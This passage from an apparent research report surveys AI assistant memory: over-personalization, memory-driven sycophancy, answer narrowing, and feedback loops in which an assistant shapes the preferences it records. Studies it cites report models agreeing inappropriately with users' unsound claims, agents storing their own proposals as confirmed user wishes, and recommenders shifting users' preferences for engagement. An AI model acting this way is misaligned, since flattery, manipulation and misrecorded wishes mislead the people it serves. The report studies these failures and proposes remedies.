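Better search wouldn't solve this, because the preference is on topic for both requests in a pair. A classifier given only the preference and the request marked the preference for use with both requests in 99.4% of pairs. Telling models in a stricter prompt that a preference can be true without applying helped somewhat. With this prompt, GPT-6 Astra used the preference in both written answers in 54% of pairs, down from 71%, and got both answers right in 26.8%, up from 17.9%. But in the multiple-choice test, the prompt also made seven of the eight models use preferences less often when those preferences did apply.

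### Why the decision needs its own step

In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (September 2026) offer an explanation for why a model would recognise a suitable reply and then write an unsuitable one. They tested four open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Some tests involved formal messages, where a user's preferences about tone or nicknames suit some recipients and not others.

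Gemma-4-31B correctly suppressed 99% of the preferences that didn't belong when it only had to label each one "apply" or "suppress". But when it had to write the message, it used so many of them that it scored 9.44 on a leakage scale from 1 to 10. Simple classifiers could still recover the right label from the models' internal states during the writing task, so the relevant information hadn't been lost.

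To find out what changed, Jang and colleagues measured how strongly each model leaned towards one label:

s = log p(apply) − log p(suppress)

The experiment compared prompts that asked for labels alone with prompts that asked for labels and then a personalised answer. The measurement was taken before the model had written any of the answer. Asking for an answer raised s for every model and dataset, while asking for a fixed phrase such as "Task completed." had no such effect. For Ministral-3-8B and formal messages, s rose by about 3, which multiplies the odds of "apply" by about 20. The models became much more inclined to choose "apply", but their ability to rank suitable preferences above unsuitable ones barely changed.

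A shift like this is fairly easy to correct. The researchers estimated its average size on separate examples and subtracted it from s before the model chose a label. Ministral-3-8B then suppressed 71% of unsuitable preferences in formal messages, up from 15%. The correction requires access to the model's probabilities. A simpler method is to have the model choose the labels in a separate call, with no mention of an answer, and then add those labels to the prompt for the answer. The table gives the range of leakage scores across the four models.

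| Kind of preference | Answering directly | After a separate decision |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences for formal messages | 9.04 to 9.51 | 1.06 to 3.32 |
| Other preferences, stated outright | 8.05 to 8.87 | 4.47 to 5.23 |
| Other preferences, implied by earlier conversation | 6.21 to 7.31 | 4.93 to 6.22 |

The answers followed suitable preferences about as well as before, and often better. The improvement was smallest for implied preferences, which are closest to what an assistant would have to infer. The models correctly labelled only 66% to 75% of unsuitable implied preferences even when labelling was their whole task, so the labels from a separate step were less reliable.

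Telling a model to decide whether a remembered preference applies and then answer in the same prompt isn't enough, because the request for an answer already biases the decision. The two-step remedy in *Remembered as Brief* avoids a similar problem by settling the essential points before adding the profile. Li and colleagues may have encountered the same bias. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 81% to 53% when it had to call a tool instead of naming an action, although the two prompts also differed in other ways.

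A separate call takes time and money, and most requests don't involve a doubtful preference. The assistant could reserve the call for entries with an inferred scope and for answers where a mistake would be serious.

### Remembering what the user believes

Some memory entries record opinions, such as a belief about diet or a claim to be good at investing. These can make an assistant sycophantic, so that it agrees with or flatters the user when it should correct them. *Memadapter* (2026) cites research that found memory systems can preserve and amplify users' mistaken beliefs, and that agreement can build up across sessions.

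Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the most alarming figures in *PersistBench*. They tested 18 models on 200 cases where a memory from one part of life could intrude on another, and on 200 where a user's beliefs or self-image could distort an objective answer. The median failure rate was 53% on the first set and 97.8% on the second. The researchers used an automated search to find memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a case as a failure if any one of a model's three answers was bad, so these rates don't estimate how often assistants fail in everyday use. Still, failures became much rarer when the researchers swapped in unrelated memories or turned memory off, so the stored entries were largely responsible.

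For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students at US colleges take their ordinary questions to a study chatbot for two weeks. The students sent 90 messages each on average. The researchers then had five models give personal advice with and without context from these conversations, and measured how often the advice failed to point out any wrongdoing by the person asking. A memory profile distilled from the conversations increased these failures by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. Llama's failures did increase when it was given the raw conversations, and even when it was given invented conversations unrelated to the user.

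In the same study, explanations of political topics took on the user's point of view only when the model could accurately infer that user's politics from the conversations. An inferred entry can therefore skew an explanation because it is accurate, and better-calibrated guesses wouldn't prevent that.

Neither study fully separates flattery from agreement the user deserves. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to do so in a more recent Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, recorded in advance whether each claim was sound, and counted only agreement the claim didn't merit. Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The rate rose in every model, by from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini.

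In the controls, a different person's profile made little difference to inappropriate agreement, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced it. Personal conversation raised it by about 2 points, even when the conversation was somebody else's. The user's own profile also had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. These results suggest that the problem is a description that matches the person asking, rather than extra text alone.

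The 7-point effect in the Meta study is probably a better guide than the near-total failure in *PersistBench*, because the Meta messages weren't selected for having already made other models fail. But the Meta team wrote them to invite agreement, and the users were synthetic. A profile hardly changed the behavior of two of the stronger models, GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus, in the studies that included them, so the effect isn't inevitable.

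A "stated" label can mislead when an entry records a belief about the world, because users are the authority on what they want but not on whether a diet cures migraines. "The user said that cutting out gluten cured their migraines" is a good record of a statement. It gives the assistant a reason to suggest gluten-free recipes, but not to tell the user that the treatment works. Storing it as a belief, separately from the user's preferences, would make that distinction easier to respect.

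### Leaving entries out of the prompt

The simplest way to prevent all these problems is to withhold memories from the answering model, but this also removes useful ones. Pulipaka and colleagues supplied only memories whose meaning was close enough to the question. At the strictest setting, failures from intrusive memories fell from 50% to 0% and sycophantic answers from 88% to 14%. But the model also failed to make full use of a helpful memory in 97% of the cases that called for one, up from 20%. When another language model chose the memories, fewer useful ones were lost, but intrusive memories still caused failures in 31% of cases and sycophancy hardly changed. A belief about investing is highly relevant to a question about investing, so a relevance filter lets it through.

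A finer filter can keep, drop or rewrite an entry. Sharma, Dlugosz and Zhou (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, tested one on four open models and found that it preserved substantially more accuracy than removing all memories. Rewriting is useful when only part of an entry is relevant. For the generator question, "Gets anxious about numbers and prefers short answers" could become "Use plain wording", which gives the assistant no reason to omit the carbon monoxide warning.

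Most of these tests rely on researchers, or models they chose, to decide when a preference belongs in an answer. Users may disagree with those decisions and with one another. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead collects users' judgements of answers that use their memories in different ways, and trains a model to predict those judgements. This should work well for matters of taste, such as whether the traveller enjoys an assistant that mentions past trips. It is less suited to warnings and false beliefs, because users can't mark an answer down for omitting a danger they don't know about, and may well prefer an answer that agrees with them.

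## Keeping the assistant from creating the preferences it records

Suppose the assistant had influenced the traveller's three quiet bookings, which this report has so far treated as free choices. It had already guessed, from a remark about a noisy flight, that the traveller likes quiet places, and it put quiet restaurants at the top of every list. The traveller was usually in a hurry and booked the first place with a free table. The assistant then stored the three bookings as evidence for the guess that had helped produce them.

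This loop is an example of lock-in. The guess changes what the assistant offers, the offer changes what the user chooses, and the system stores the choice as confirmation of the guess. The assistant, now more confident, may drop lively restaurants from the next list, so the traveller can no longer prove the guess wrong by booking one. Every entry in the record is accurate, since the traveller did book all three places.

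If the traveller still enjoys lively restaurants but no longer sees any on the list, only the record is wrong. If they come to like quiet restaurants because those are the ones they know, this is an induced preference shift, meaning that the system serving a person has changed what they want. The booking history can look the same in both cases.

### The three bookings again

In the earlier calculation, each quiet booking had a likelihood ratio of 2 (40% against 20%), and three of them raised the probability of the preference from 0.30 to 0.77.

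Putting quiet places first makes everyone more likely to book them. Suppose people with the preference now do so 70% of the time and other people 60%. Each booking has a ratio of only 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, and the calculation becomes

odds = 3/7 × (0.7/0.6)³ ≈ 0.68

which is a probability of 0.40. If the assistant lists nothing but quiet restaurants, everybody who uses the list books one. The ratio is then 1, and the probability stays at 0.30 however many bookings there are.

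The error grows with time. The table follows a traveller who does not have the preference and makes ten bookings in the expected proportions.

| How the assistant orders the list | Quiet bookings | Lively bookings | Confidence if the system ignores the order | Confidence if it allows for the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No particular order | 2 | 8 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Quiet places first | 6 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

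Bookings gradually correct a wrong guess when the list is unordered. But when the list puts quiet places first, a system that doesn't account for its own influence assigns the wrong guess a higher probability as bookings accumulate. The percentages are invented, but the same thing happens whenever the list affects bookings strongly enough.

A system can make this correction only if it has a record of what it offered. The entry "Booked a quiet restaurant on 9 March" could describe a deliberate search or a tap on the first result, so memory has to include the options and their order as well as the choice.

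The same reasoning applies to the hotel outside the centre. Suppose 20% of travellers prefer such hotels, and 90% of them would accept the assistant's cheaper suggestion, as would 75% of everyone else. Because most travellers would accept whether or not they have the preference, acceptance raises its probability only from 0.20 to 0.23. A refusal would be more informative, lowering the probability to 0.09.

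*Human-Oriented World Model* (Hou, Mou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a suitable form of record as part of a framework for systems that support a person over many encounters, such as a sports coach. The framework, which they have not yet tested, stores the proposal, the person's response, the action taken and the outcome as separate items, because acceptance shows only that the person took part in a proposal. The traveller's record already covers the first three for the hotel, but not the outcome. If the traveller later complained about the long tram ride, the assistant would learn more from the complaint than it did from the acceptance.

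### What recommender systems taught

Researchers studied this loop in recommender systems before chat assistants had memory. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) distinguished filter bubbles from echo chambers, which people often confuse. They defined a filter bubble as the limited selection a system shows, and an echo chamber as the change in a user's interest through repeated exposure. A filter bubble can exist without an echo chamber if the user's tastes don't change.

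In Jiang and colleagues' model, the user has a level of interest in each item. The system shows some items, and the user's interest in each of those rises or falls depending on whether they click on it. Interests "degenerate" when they drift without limit from where they started. Jiang and colleagues proved that this happens under fairly mild conditions, for example if strong interests tend to grow and weak ones to shrink.

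They then simulated five recommenders, each showing five items at a time. All except a random one soon settled on the same few items. The two that narrowed their selections fastest had perfect information, one about the user's current interests and the other about which interests would grow fastest. Two others had to learn from clicks, so they kept trying unfamiliar items and narrowed more slowly. Random selection was slowest. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't prevent narrowing, because a system that reads a small preference correctly can turn it into a large one by acting on it every time.

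Showing users unfamiliar items usually slowed the drift, but it could also speed it up by uncovering the items whose appeal would grow fastest. Even random selection only delayed it. A more reliable remedy was a steady supply of new items, so that the system could limit how often it showed any one of them. But the simulated users had reinforcement built in. A real diner may get bored after the fourth quiet restaurant and break the loop without any change to the system.

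In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences before it goes live. They train a model on logs of what users saw and chose to estimate a user's next preferences, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. They can then simulate how the same users' preferences would change under a different recommender.

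Deciding which changes are bad is harder. Carroll and colleagues avoided the question by naming some changes they were willing to trust, which they called safe shifts. Their reference points were the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. They scored the items users chose by both of these and by the user's preferences under the actual recommender, and trained some recommenders to do well on all three.

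| Recommender | Value by the user's preferences at the time | By their initial preferences | By their preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims for the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Aims for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next choice, with penalty for shifts | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender looks best in the first column because it moved users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Judged by their original preferences, the items they ended up choosing had no value. The penalty reduced engagement somewhat but removed most of the shift. It also worked when the researchers trained the recommender on simulated users learned from the logs, and this is the only version of the training a company could safely use.

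The tests used only simulated users, in a setting chosen so that a long-term recommender could gain from changing them. The penalty also applies to welcome changes. Someone whose assistant introduces them to jazz may be delighted, even though their preferences have moved away from both reference points. For an assistant's memory, the most useful part is the first step, because it shows that estimating the shifts requires a record of the lists users chose from as well as their choices.

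An assistant that only follows its stored guesses is most like the recommender in the first row, which does not plan to change its users. That recommender still moved them in the same direction as the long-term one, though much less.

### Memory makes answers more alike

*MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from October, tests the first step of the loop, in which a guess changes what the assistant offers. It measures how much less varied a model's answers become when it uses memory. Tan, Sun and colleagues extracted preferences from real conversations in 35 languages and wrote 1,000 questions on related subjects. For instance, a user might prefer Python for one kind of cloud program, and the question would ask for a programming language for something quite different. Python would be a natural answer, but so would several other languages.

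Six models answered each question ten times under each condition. Another model grouped the answers so that two counted as the same if a user who had seen one would gain little from the other. The researchers then calculated the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ p<sub>j</sub> log₂ p<sub>j</sub>

where p<sub>j</sub> is the share of answers in group j. If five answers recommend Python, three Go and two Java, the entropy is 1.49 bits. If nine recommend Python and one recommends Go, it is 0.47. The table shows the average change compared with having no memory.

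| What the model received | Number of different answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation history | +2% | +2% |
| Past sessions found by simple search | −17% | −23% |
| MemoryOS | −17% | −22% |
| MemoryBank | −29% | −40% |
| A-Mem | −29% | −40% |
| Mem0 | −34% | −47% |

Average entropy across the five memory methods was 34.7% lower than with the full history. With memory, all ten answers were equivalent for about 34% of questions, compared with 6% without memory and 9.5% with the full history. The effect was largest in GPT-6 Sol, which gave an average of 3.67 different answers without memory and 2.16 with Mem0.

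The full history contained the same preference, but as one remark among dozens of conversations on other subjects. A memory system pulls the remark out, shortens it and puts it next to the question, where it is hard for the model to treat as a minor detail. In line with this, the loss of variety generally shrank as Tan and colleagues added more unrelated conversations to the history.

Users could do little about it. Asking for diverse answers in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a chat, had almost no effect. Rewording the question ten different ways helped models both with and without memory, but the gap between them remained. Raising the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choice more random, didn't close the gap either.

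Less variety is sometimes acceptable. Some users would be happy to hear "Python" every time, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that people could disagree about whether a given preference applied. They also kept only questions that had drawn varied answers in a preliminary test, so variety could fall further than it would with ordinary questions. Users rarely ask an assistant the same question ten times. The harm would build up over months as successive suggestions favored the same option, but the benchmark used fixed histories and did not track that buildup.

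Chen and colleagues found agents that recorded proposals as confirmed when the user had ignored them. So there is fairly good evidence that assistants narrow what they offer and that they can mistake their own proposals for the user's wishes. It is still an open question how much people change between the offer and the record.

### How far people's wants move

Field evidence on whether recommender systems narrow what people watch and read is mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of the film site MovieLens in which both the films recommended and the films people watched became less varied over time, and a Facebook study in which users' own choices narrowed what they read more than the algorithm did. Several studies of online news found no such narrowing. The later literature review in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) lists randomised trials and observational studies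 that found echo chambers, others that found the opposite, and systematic reviews that were inconclusive.

The evidence for short-term influence is stronger. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, changing what appeared in people's feeds changed the emotions they expressed in their own posts. This shows an effect on behaviour, but it doesn't show a lasting change in what people want.

Qiu and colleagues are concerned with what happens to a whole population. They use "lock-in" for a state in which one set of ideas becomes dominant and hard to dislodge. In their model, an AI learns from its users' beliefs, the users learn from the AI, and each side treats the other as an independent source. A user's opinion therefore comes back to them as apparent support, and they count it twice. With N participants, one of them the AI, everyone ends up with a false belief if

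(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is how much weight the AI gives each user's belief and λ₂ is how much weight each user gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other side's belief as much as one's own. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough.

The same formula is more encouraging for a private memory. With only one user, N is 2 and the condition becomes λ₁λ₂ > 1, which requires at least one side to trust the other more than itself. But the model also assumes that users keep making observations that the AI doesn't influence. A traveller who eats only at restaurants from the assistant's list makes few of these, so the formula is less reassuring in their case.

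The researchers looked for the population effect in about 838,000 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat. The variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages fell over time among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. But the trend turned downward after each of three model updates, as expected under the hypothesis if each new version had learned from recent users. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The study also concerns models that everyone shares, so it can't show what a personal memory does.

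The best recent evidence about individuals comes from politics and suggests that slow, hidden influence is weak. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, or 21 points.

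This result counts against the idea that an assistant can steadily remake people without their noticing, but it is less reassuring about hotel recommendations. The covert chatbot could influence people only when its subject came up, whereas someone who plans every trip with an assistant raises the subject each time. Many people also have a view on economic policy before they open a chat, while the traveller may have had no view on hotels outside the centre. Psychological research suggests that making a choice can itself increase a person's liking for what they chose, most often when their preference was weak or uncertain to begin with. A person who asks where to stay has also invited the assistant to influence them openly, so a recommendation is more like the third group's conversation than the first's, although a list of hotels involves far less argument.

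Even open persuasion may not last. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with an AI moved people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points immediately afterwards. When the researchers contacted the same people again in September, 1.9 points of that effect remained. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

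If an assistant talks a user into liking early flights, and the system stores "prefers early flights" that evening, the entry can remain for years after the user's enthusiasm fades. The system may then revive that enthusiasm by putting early flights at the top of every search. The entry should record that the user stated the preference just after the assistant argued for it, and the system should check it again before relying on it.

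### Which version of a person to serve

Suppose the shift does last, and after a year of quiet restaurants the traveller dislikes lively ones. They are satisfied with the assistant, but a year ago they might have found this outcome sad. Should the assistant serve the new preference or try to restore the old one?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) shows how hard it is to give a general answer. In its example, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. Both instructions are stated preferences. For a system trained to maximise her future satisfaction, the easiest approach might be to soothe her worries about her health until she eats badly without guilt and is sincerely pleased with the help.

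They make the problem precise by changing how a standard model of decision-making assigns value to outcomes. The standard model uses a fixed reward function, but theirs depends on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can change. In their simplest case, an AI can expose a person named Bob to conspiracy theories. Before exposure, Bob wants never to see them, but afterward he always wants to, so no single policy is best by both reward functions.

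One option is to score each moment by what Bob wants at that moment. The first exposure then scores −100 and each later one scores +100, so the total is positive from the third exposure on, and a system that plans more than two steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Many recommenders that aim for long-term engagement work roughly this way, since they value each click by what the user wants at the time.

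The opposite is to score everything by what Bob wanted at the start. This protects Bob if he starts using the system before he has seen any conspiracy theories, but if he starts afterwards, the system will keep showing them to him even if he would have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. A therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial wishes could likewise encourage the unhealthy thought patterns the client came with. An assistant that treats every old memory entry as binding makes the same mistake on a smaller scale.

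"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight definitions of serving a person whose preferences can change. Each definition either allowed influence that seems objectionable or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable action. The paper still gives a practical reason for hope, which is that people help one another acceptably all the time without having solved this problem.

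Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper, propose limits on influence instead of a choice between the earlier and the later person. They argue that systems can't avoid shaping preferences, so designers should govern how it happens. A system should try to improve the person's wellbeing, but only in ways that meet five conditions:

- It shouldn't create lasting conflict between short-term wants and deeper commitments.
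- The person should endorse the result when they look back.
- Their preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast because of the system.
- The system shouldn't make them more mistaken about relevant facts.
- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

The third condition shows both the appeal of the approach and its difficulty. Let θ<sub>t</sub> be the person's preferences at time t, π the system under test and π₀ a baseline for comparison, such as minimal intervention. The influence at time t is

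Δ<sub>t</sub> = d(E<sub>π</sub>[θ<sub>t</sub>], E<sub>π₀</sub>[θ<sub>t</sub>])

which is the distance between the person's expected preferences with the system and with the baseline. Each Δ<sub>t</sub> must stay below one limit and their sum below another.

Kanwal and Tran leave the distance measure, the limits and the baseline open, and the result depends on all three. An assistant that favours quiet restaurants has some influence compared with an unordered list, but may have none compared with a travel agent who always recommends the same quiet bistro. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention works badly in some cases, such as addiction, where leaving a person's preferences alone may preserve the harm. If a system were equally likely to push someone strongly towards quiet restaurants or strongly towards lively ones, comparing expected preferences could show zero influence because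 the two possibilities could cancel out.

Alice's case shows the weakness of the second condition, which asks for the person's judgement after the system has had every chance to influence it. The limits on influence are supposed to prevent the system from shaping that judgement, so the proposal depends heavily on how strict they are, and nobody has set numbers for them. No experiments support the proposal, and the paper presents it as a starting point.

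Everyday memory requires less theory. A user's current statements about their own tastes should normally count for more than their earlier ones, even if the assistant contributed to the change, because the alternative is to overrule the user. If an earlier instruction was meant to bind them later, as Alice's was, the assistant should remind them of it once before the order goes through. The last of the five conditions is easy to follow when the assistant is only guessing at a preference. If it isn't sure that the traveller wants quiet places, it can keep some lively ones on the list.

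### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is never to store the assistant's own suggestion as the user's wish, which is why the traveller's record lists the Lisbon hotel as an observation. This rule needs no probabilities and would remove the worst errors that Chen and colleagues found. It wouldn't address the influence of list order, though, because an assistant that puts quiet places first hasn't literally suggested a preference for quiet.

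Logging the options the assistant offers deals with the less obvious cases. The log must include the options, their order and the reason for that order, including any memory entry that affected it. Suppose the log shows that the assistant put quiet places first for two of the three bookings, but the traveller asked for the third restaurant by name. The first two bookings then have a ratio of 1.17 each and the third keeps its ratio of 2, which gives a probability of 0.54. The log takes up far more room than the preference and holds details that the user may not expect an assistant to keep. Storing only the top few options would reduce both problems, and would still capture most of the influence if people rarely look further down the list.

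Discounting influenced choices is sound in principle, but it requires knowing how strong the influence was. The 0.7 and 0.6 in the example are guesses, and a real system would start with guesses too. Discounting also makes learning very slow. If the traveller chose a quiet restaurant from a quiet-first list ten times, the probability would reach only 0.67, which is lower than it was after three free choices. A person who loves quiet restaurants would look almost the same to the system as someone who always picks the first result.

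Varying the suggestions addresses the cause of that problem. If the assistant sometimes shuffles the list, a quiet booking from the shuffled list has its full ratio of 2, which is as much evidence as four or five bookings from the quiet-first list. Comparing shuffled and ordered lists across many users would also show how much the order matters, so the developer could replace the guessed 0.7 and 0.6 with measurements. Some lists will suit the user less well. That matters little for restaurants, but the assistant shouldn't shuffle anything where a poor choice would have serious consequences. It should also never set aside a stated limit to get better data, for example by suggesting a steakhouse to a vegetarian.

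The *MemBubble* results suggest that asking a model for variety has little effect, so the variety has to come from the system's design. The assistant could generate the options without the inferred preference, then use the preference only to order them. The lively restaurants would then stay on the list, but further down. This resembles the two-step method that kept safety warnings in short answers, but nobody seems to have tested this kind of ordering as a protection against lock-in.

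No one in this line of research has followed the complete loop, from a stored guess through months of suggestions to a change in what the user wants. Qiu and colleagues point out that companies with deployed chatbots are in the best position to run randomised trials of such feedback. A company could let inferred preferences shape suggestions for half of its volunteers but not for the other half. After six months, everyone would choose from the same unordered lists. If the two halves chose differently, the memory would have changed what people wanted. Similar choices despite diverging stored profiles would mean that only the records had become inaccurate.

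## Letting users see, correct and delete what was inferred

A trial like that would take months, but the traveller could spot a wrong guess in seconds if the assistant showed it to them. Suppose the memory settings show "May prefer quiet restaurants". The traveller could object for several reasons, and each should change the record differently.

| What the traveller says | What happens to the guess | What happens to the three bookings |
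|---|---|---|
| "That's false" | A stated correction replaces it | They stay, because they happened |
| "That was true once" | It becomes superseded, with an end date if the traveller gives one | They stay as history |
| "True, but don't use it" | It becomes retracted and stays out of prompts | They stay, but can't bring it back into use |
| "Don't guess about this" | The system deletes it and stores a ban on the subject | They stay, but the system draws no conclusions from them on that subject |
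| "Forget it" | The system deletes it | The system deletes them too, if the traveller wants that |

A single delete button can't distinguish between a guess the user rejects as wrong and one the user wants kept private, so the system may make a rejected guess again from the same evidence, such as the user's bookings. If the guess is private, deleting it but keeping the evidence isn't enough.

A ban on guessing has to cover a whole subject, because someone who tells an assistant not to guess about their health would probably also object if it inferred "avoids gluten" from their recipes. The wording of a ban can also reveal what it is meant to protect. If other people might see the list of bans, "Don't infer anything about health" may be safer than "Don't infer pregnancy".

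### Why a correction should outrank later guesses

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), a law firm's article on AI memory, gives the hypothetical example of a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. A memory system that infers too readily records that the user is no longer allergic. This guess replaces the user's statement and could affect every later recommendation.

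A rule that only the user can replace a stated entry would prevent this, and the same rule should protect corrections. When the traveller rejects the guess about restaurants, the system should store "Has no particular preference for quiet restaurants" as a stated entry, with the traveller's words and the date. It shouldn't store "Prefers lively restaurants", because the traveller never said that.

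Treating the correction as one more piece of evidence would give it too little weight. In the earlier calculation, three independent bookings gave odds of 24 to 7, or a probability of 0.77. If travellers without the preference are thirty times more likely to deny it than travellers who have it, a denial lowers the probability to 0.10. But each new quiet booking doubles the odds, so five more bring the probability back to 0.79. The traveller would have to keep making the same correction, perhaps because of bookings that the assistant's own lists had encouraged.

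A correction can still go out of date, and the assistant can then ask about it as it would about any other stated preference.

### Removing what a conclusion rests on

*A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979) addresses a version of the deletion problem. It describes a program that records why another program holds each of its beliefs. A belief is "in" if it has at least one valid justification and "out" if it has none. A typical justification has two lists of beliefs, and it is valid if everything on the first list is in and everything on the second is out. When a belief changes, Doyle's program uses these records to find the beliefs that depend on it and checks them again.

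The guess about restaurants could have this justification:

- In: the quiet bookings of 9 March, 2 May and 14 June
- Out: "The traveller denies this preference" and "The traveller has banned guesses about restaurants"

The second list gives the traveller's correction priority over the system's guess. As long as the denial stands, the system leaves the guess out, no matter how many bookings it adds to the first list. If the traveller withdraws the denial, the guess can return.

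In Doyle's system, beliefs are either in or out, so a system that uses probabilities also has to recalculate the probabilities. Suppose the traveller once complained about a noisy room, and the assistant also used the restaurant guess to conclude that the traveller would like a hotel room away from the street. The table shows what should happen as the traveller deletes observations.

| What the traveller deletes | Guess about restaurants | Guess about hotel rooms |
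|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.77 | Rests on the restaurant guess and the complaint |
| The booking of 14 June | 0.63 | Rests on both, but is weaker |
| All three bookings | Removed | Rests on the complaint alone |
| All three bookings and the complaint | Removed | Removed |

With no bookings left, the formula would still give 0.30 for quiet restaurants, because that is the assumed share of all travellers who prefer them. There is then no longer any reason to keep an entry about this traveller.

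Doyle's program also does not let a belief support itself through a circle of other beliefs. Memory systems need the same safeguard, or two guesses that support each other could remain after the user has deleted everything they were inferred from.

Deleting records can raise the system's confidence in a guess. With four lively bookings in the record alongside the three quiet ones, the probability of the preference was 0.52. If the traveller deletes the lively bookings for privacy, a simple recalculation raises it to 0.77. The system could prevent this by not letting a deletion raise an entry's confidence, but it would then have to keep the old figure, which is a small trace of what the traveller deleted.

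Doyle's truth maintenance program keeps beliefs marked "out", meaning not currently supported, so that it can restore them with little computation. This doesn't suit privacy, because a user who says "forget it" wants the information deleted, including any quotations copied into other entries and the log of what the assistant offered.

All of this requires links between entries and their evidence, and a prose summary usually has none. One solution is to rebuild the summary from whatever remains after a deletion, as Anthropic did in Claude's older memory. The switch to separate topics made memory faster to update but removed this simple way of deleting inferences along with their evidence. Rebuilding can also bring back a guess the user has corrected, unless the system stores corrections separately and applies them at each rebuild.

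### User models that show their evidence

Users can only object to guesses they can find. Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, spent years designing user models that people could inspect, which she called "scrutable". *The um toolkit for cooperative user modelling* (Kay, 1995) describes software that breaks a user model into small components, such as whether someone knows a particular command in a text editor. Each component has a list of evidence, and each item has a source, such as something the user said or did.

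In Kay's approach, the system collects evidence and draws a conclusion only when a program requests one, using a procedure called a resolver to weigh the evidence. Different programs can use different resolvers on the same evidence, and a resolver can rank the user's own statements above their behaviour. A user who disagrees with a conclusion can look at the evidence and add to it.

This is much like the labelled store described earlier, but it is easier to inspect when each component is as narrow as one editing command. A language model can draw hundreds of conclusions from ordinary conversations, many of them about personality, health or relationships. People may not enjoy reading a list of these, even if each one comes with evidence.

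### What ChatGPT users thought of guesses about them

Monteiro and colleagues tested this in a study published in May 2026. They recruited 18 regular ChatGPT users, who uploaded their chat histories to the tool behind the sick-leave example. It used up to 100 recent conversations per person and up to four messages from each conversation. It produced 411 inferences about each participant from an average of 208 messages, and linked every inference to the messages it was based on.

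After exploring the results for 15 to 20 minutes, participants chose one inference from each of six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. The tool then added the remaining inference it rated most sensitive in each category. One person had only a single inference about relationships, so the total was 215 rather than 216. Participants rated each inference on several five-point scales, then discussed and sketched how they would want a system to handle such information.

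The 18 participants were more curious than distressed. On average, they rated their interest at 4.33 out of 5, feeling upset at 1.67 and feeling afraid at 1.72. One compared the tool to a journal because it brought out patterns they hadn't noticed when reading their own chat logs. Average comfort with the inferences was 3.97, but 14 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate. The table shows the main patterns among the inferences that caused problems. An inference can appear in more than one row.

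| How participants rated the inference | Number of 215 | An example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate and uncomfortable | 22 | A single request had become an ongoing habit |
| Accurate but uncomfortable | 15 | An inference from legal records related to gender identity |
| Accurate but not useful for the system to know | 23 | A description of how someone plans |
| Both intrusive and surprising | 23 | The user might be socially isolated |

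Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that were surprising (an average comfort rating of 1.74) than with the 12 that were intrusive but expected (3.17). Surprised participants objected more to how the system could have worked something out than to what it knew. Showing the evidence might therefore reduce some of the discomfort, although the study didn't compare inferences with and without evidence.

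Many objections were about why the user had shared something. One participant had brainstormed about acting for a business course, and the tool recorded an interest in acting. Others found inferences based on class assignments, or on messages from someone else who used the same account. Another used ChatGPT mainly for work and didn't want it to remember anything about family. These people didn't see typing something to get a task done as telling the tool a fact about themselves.

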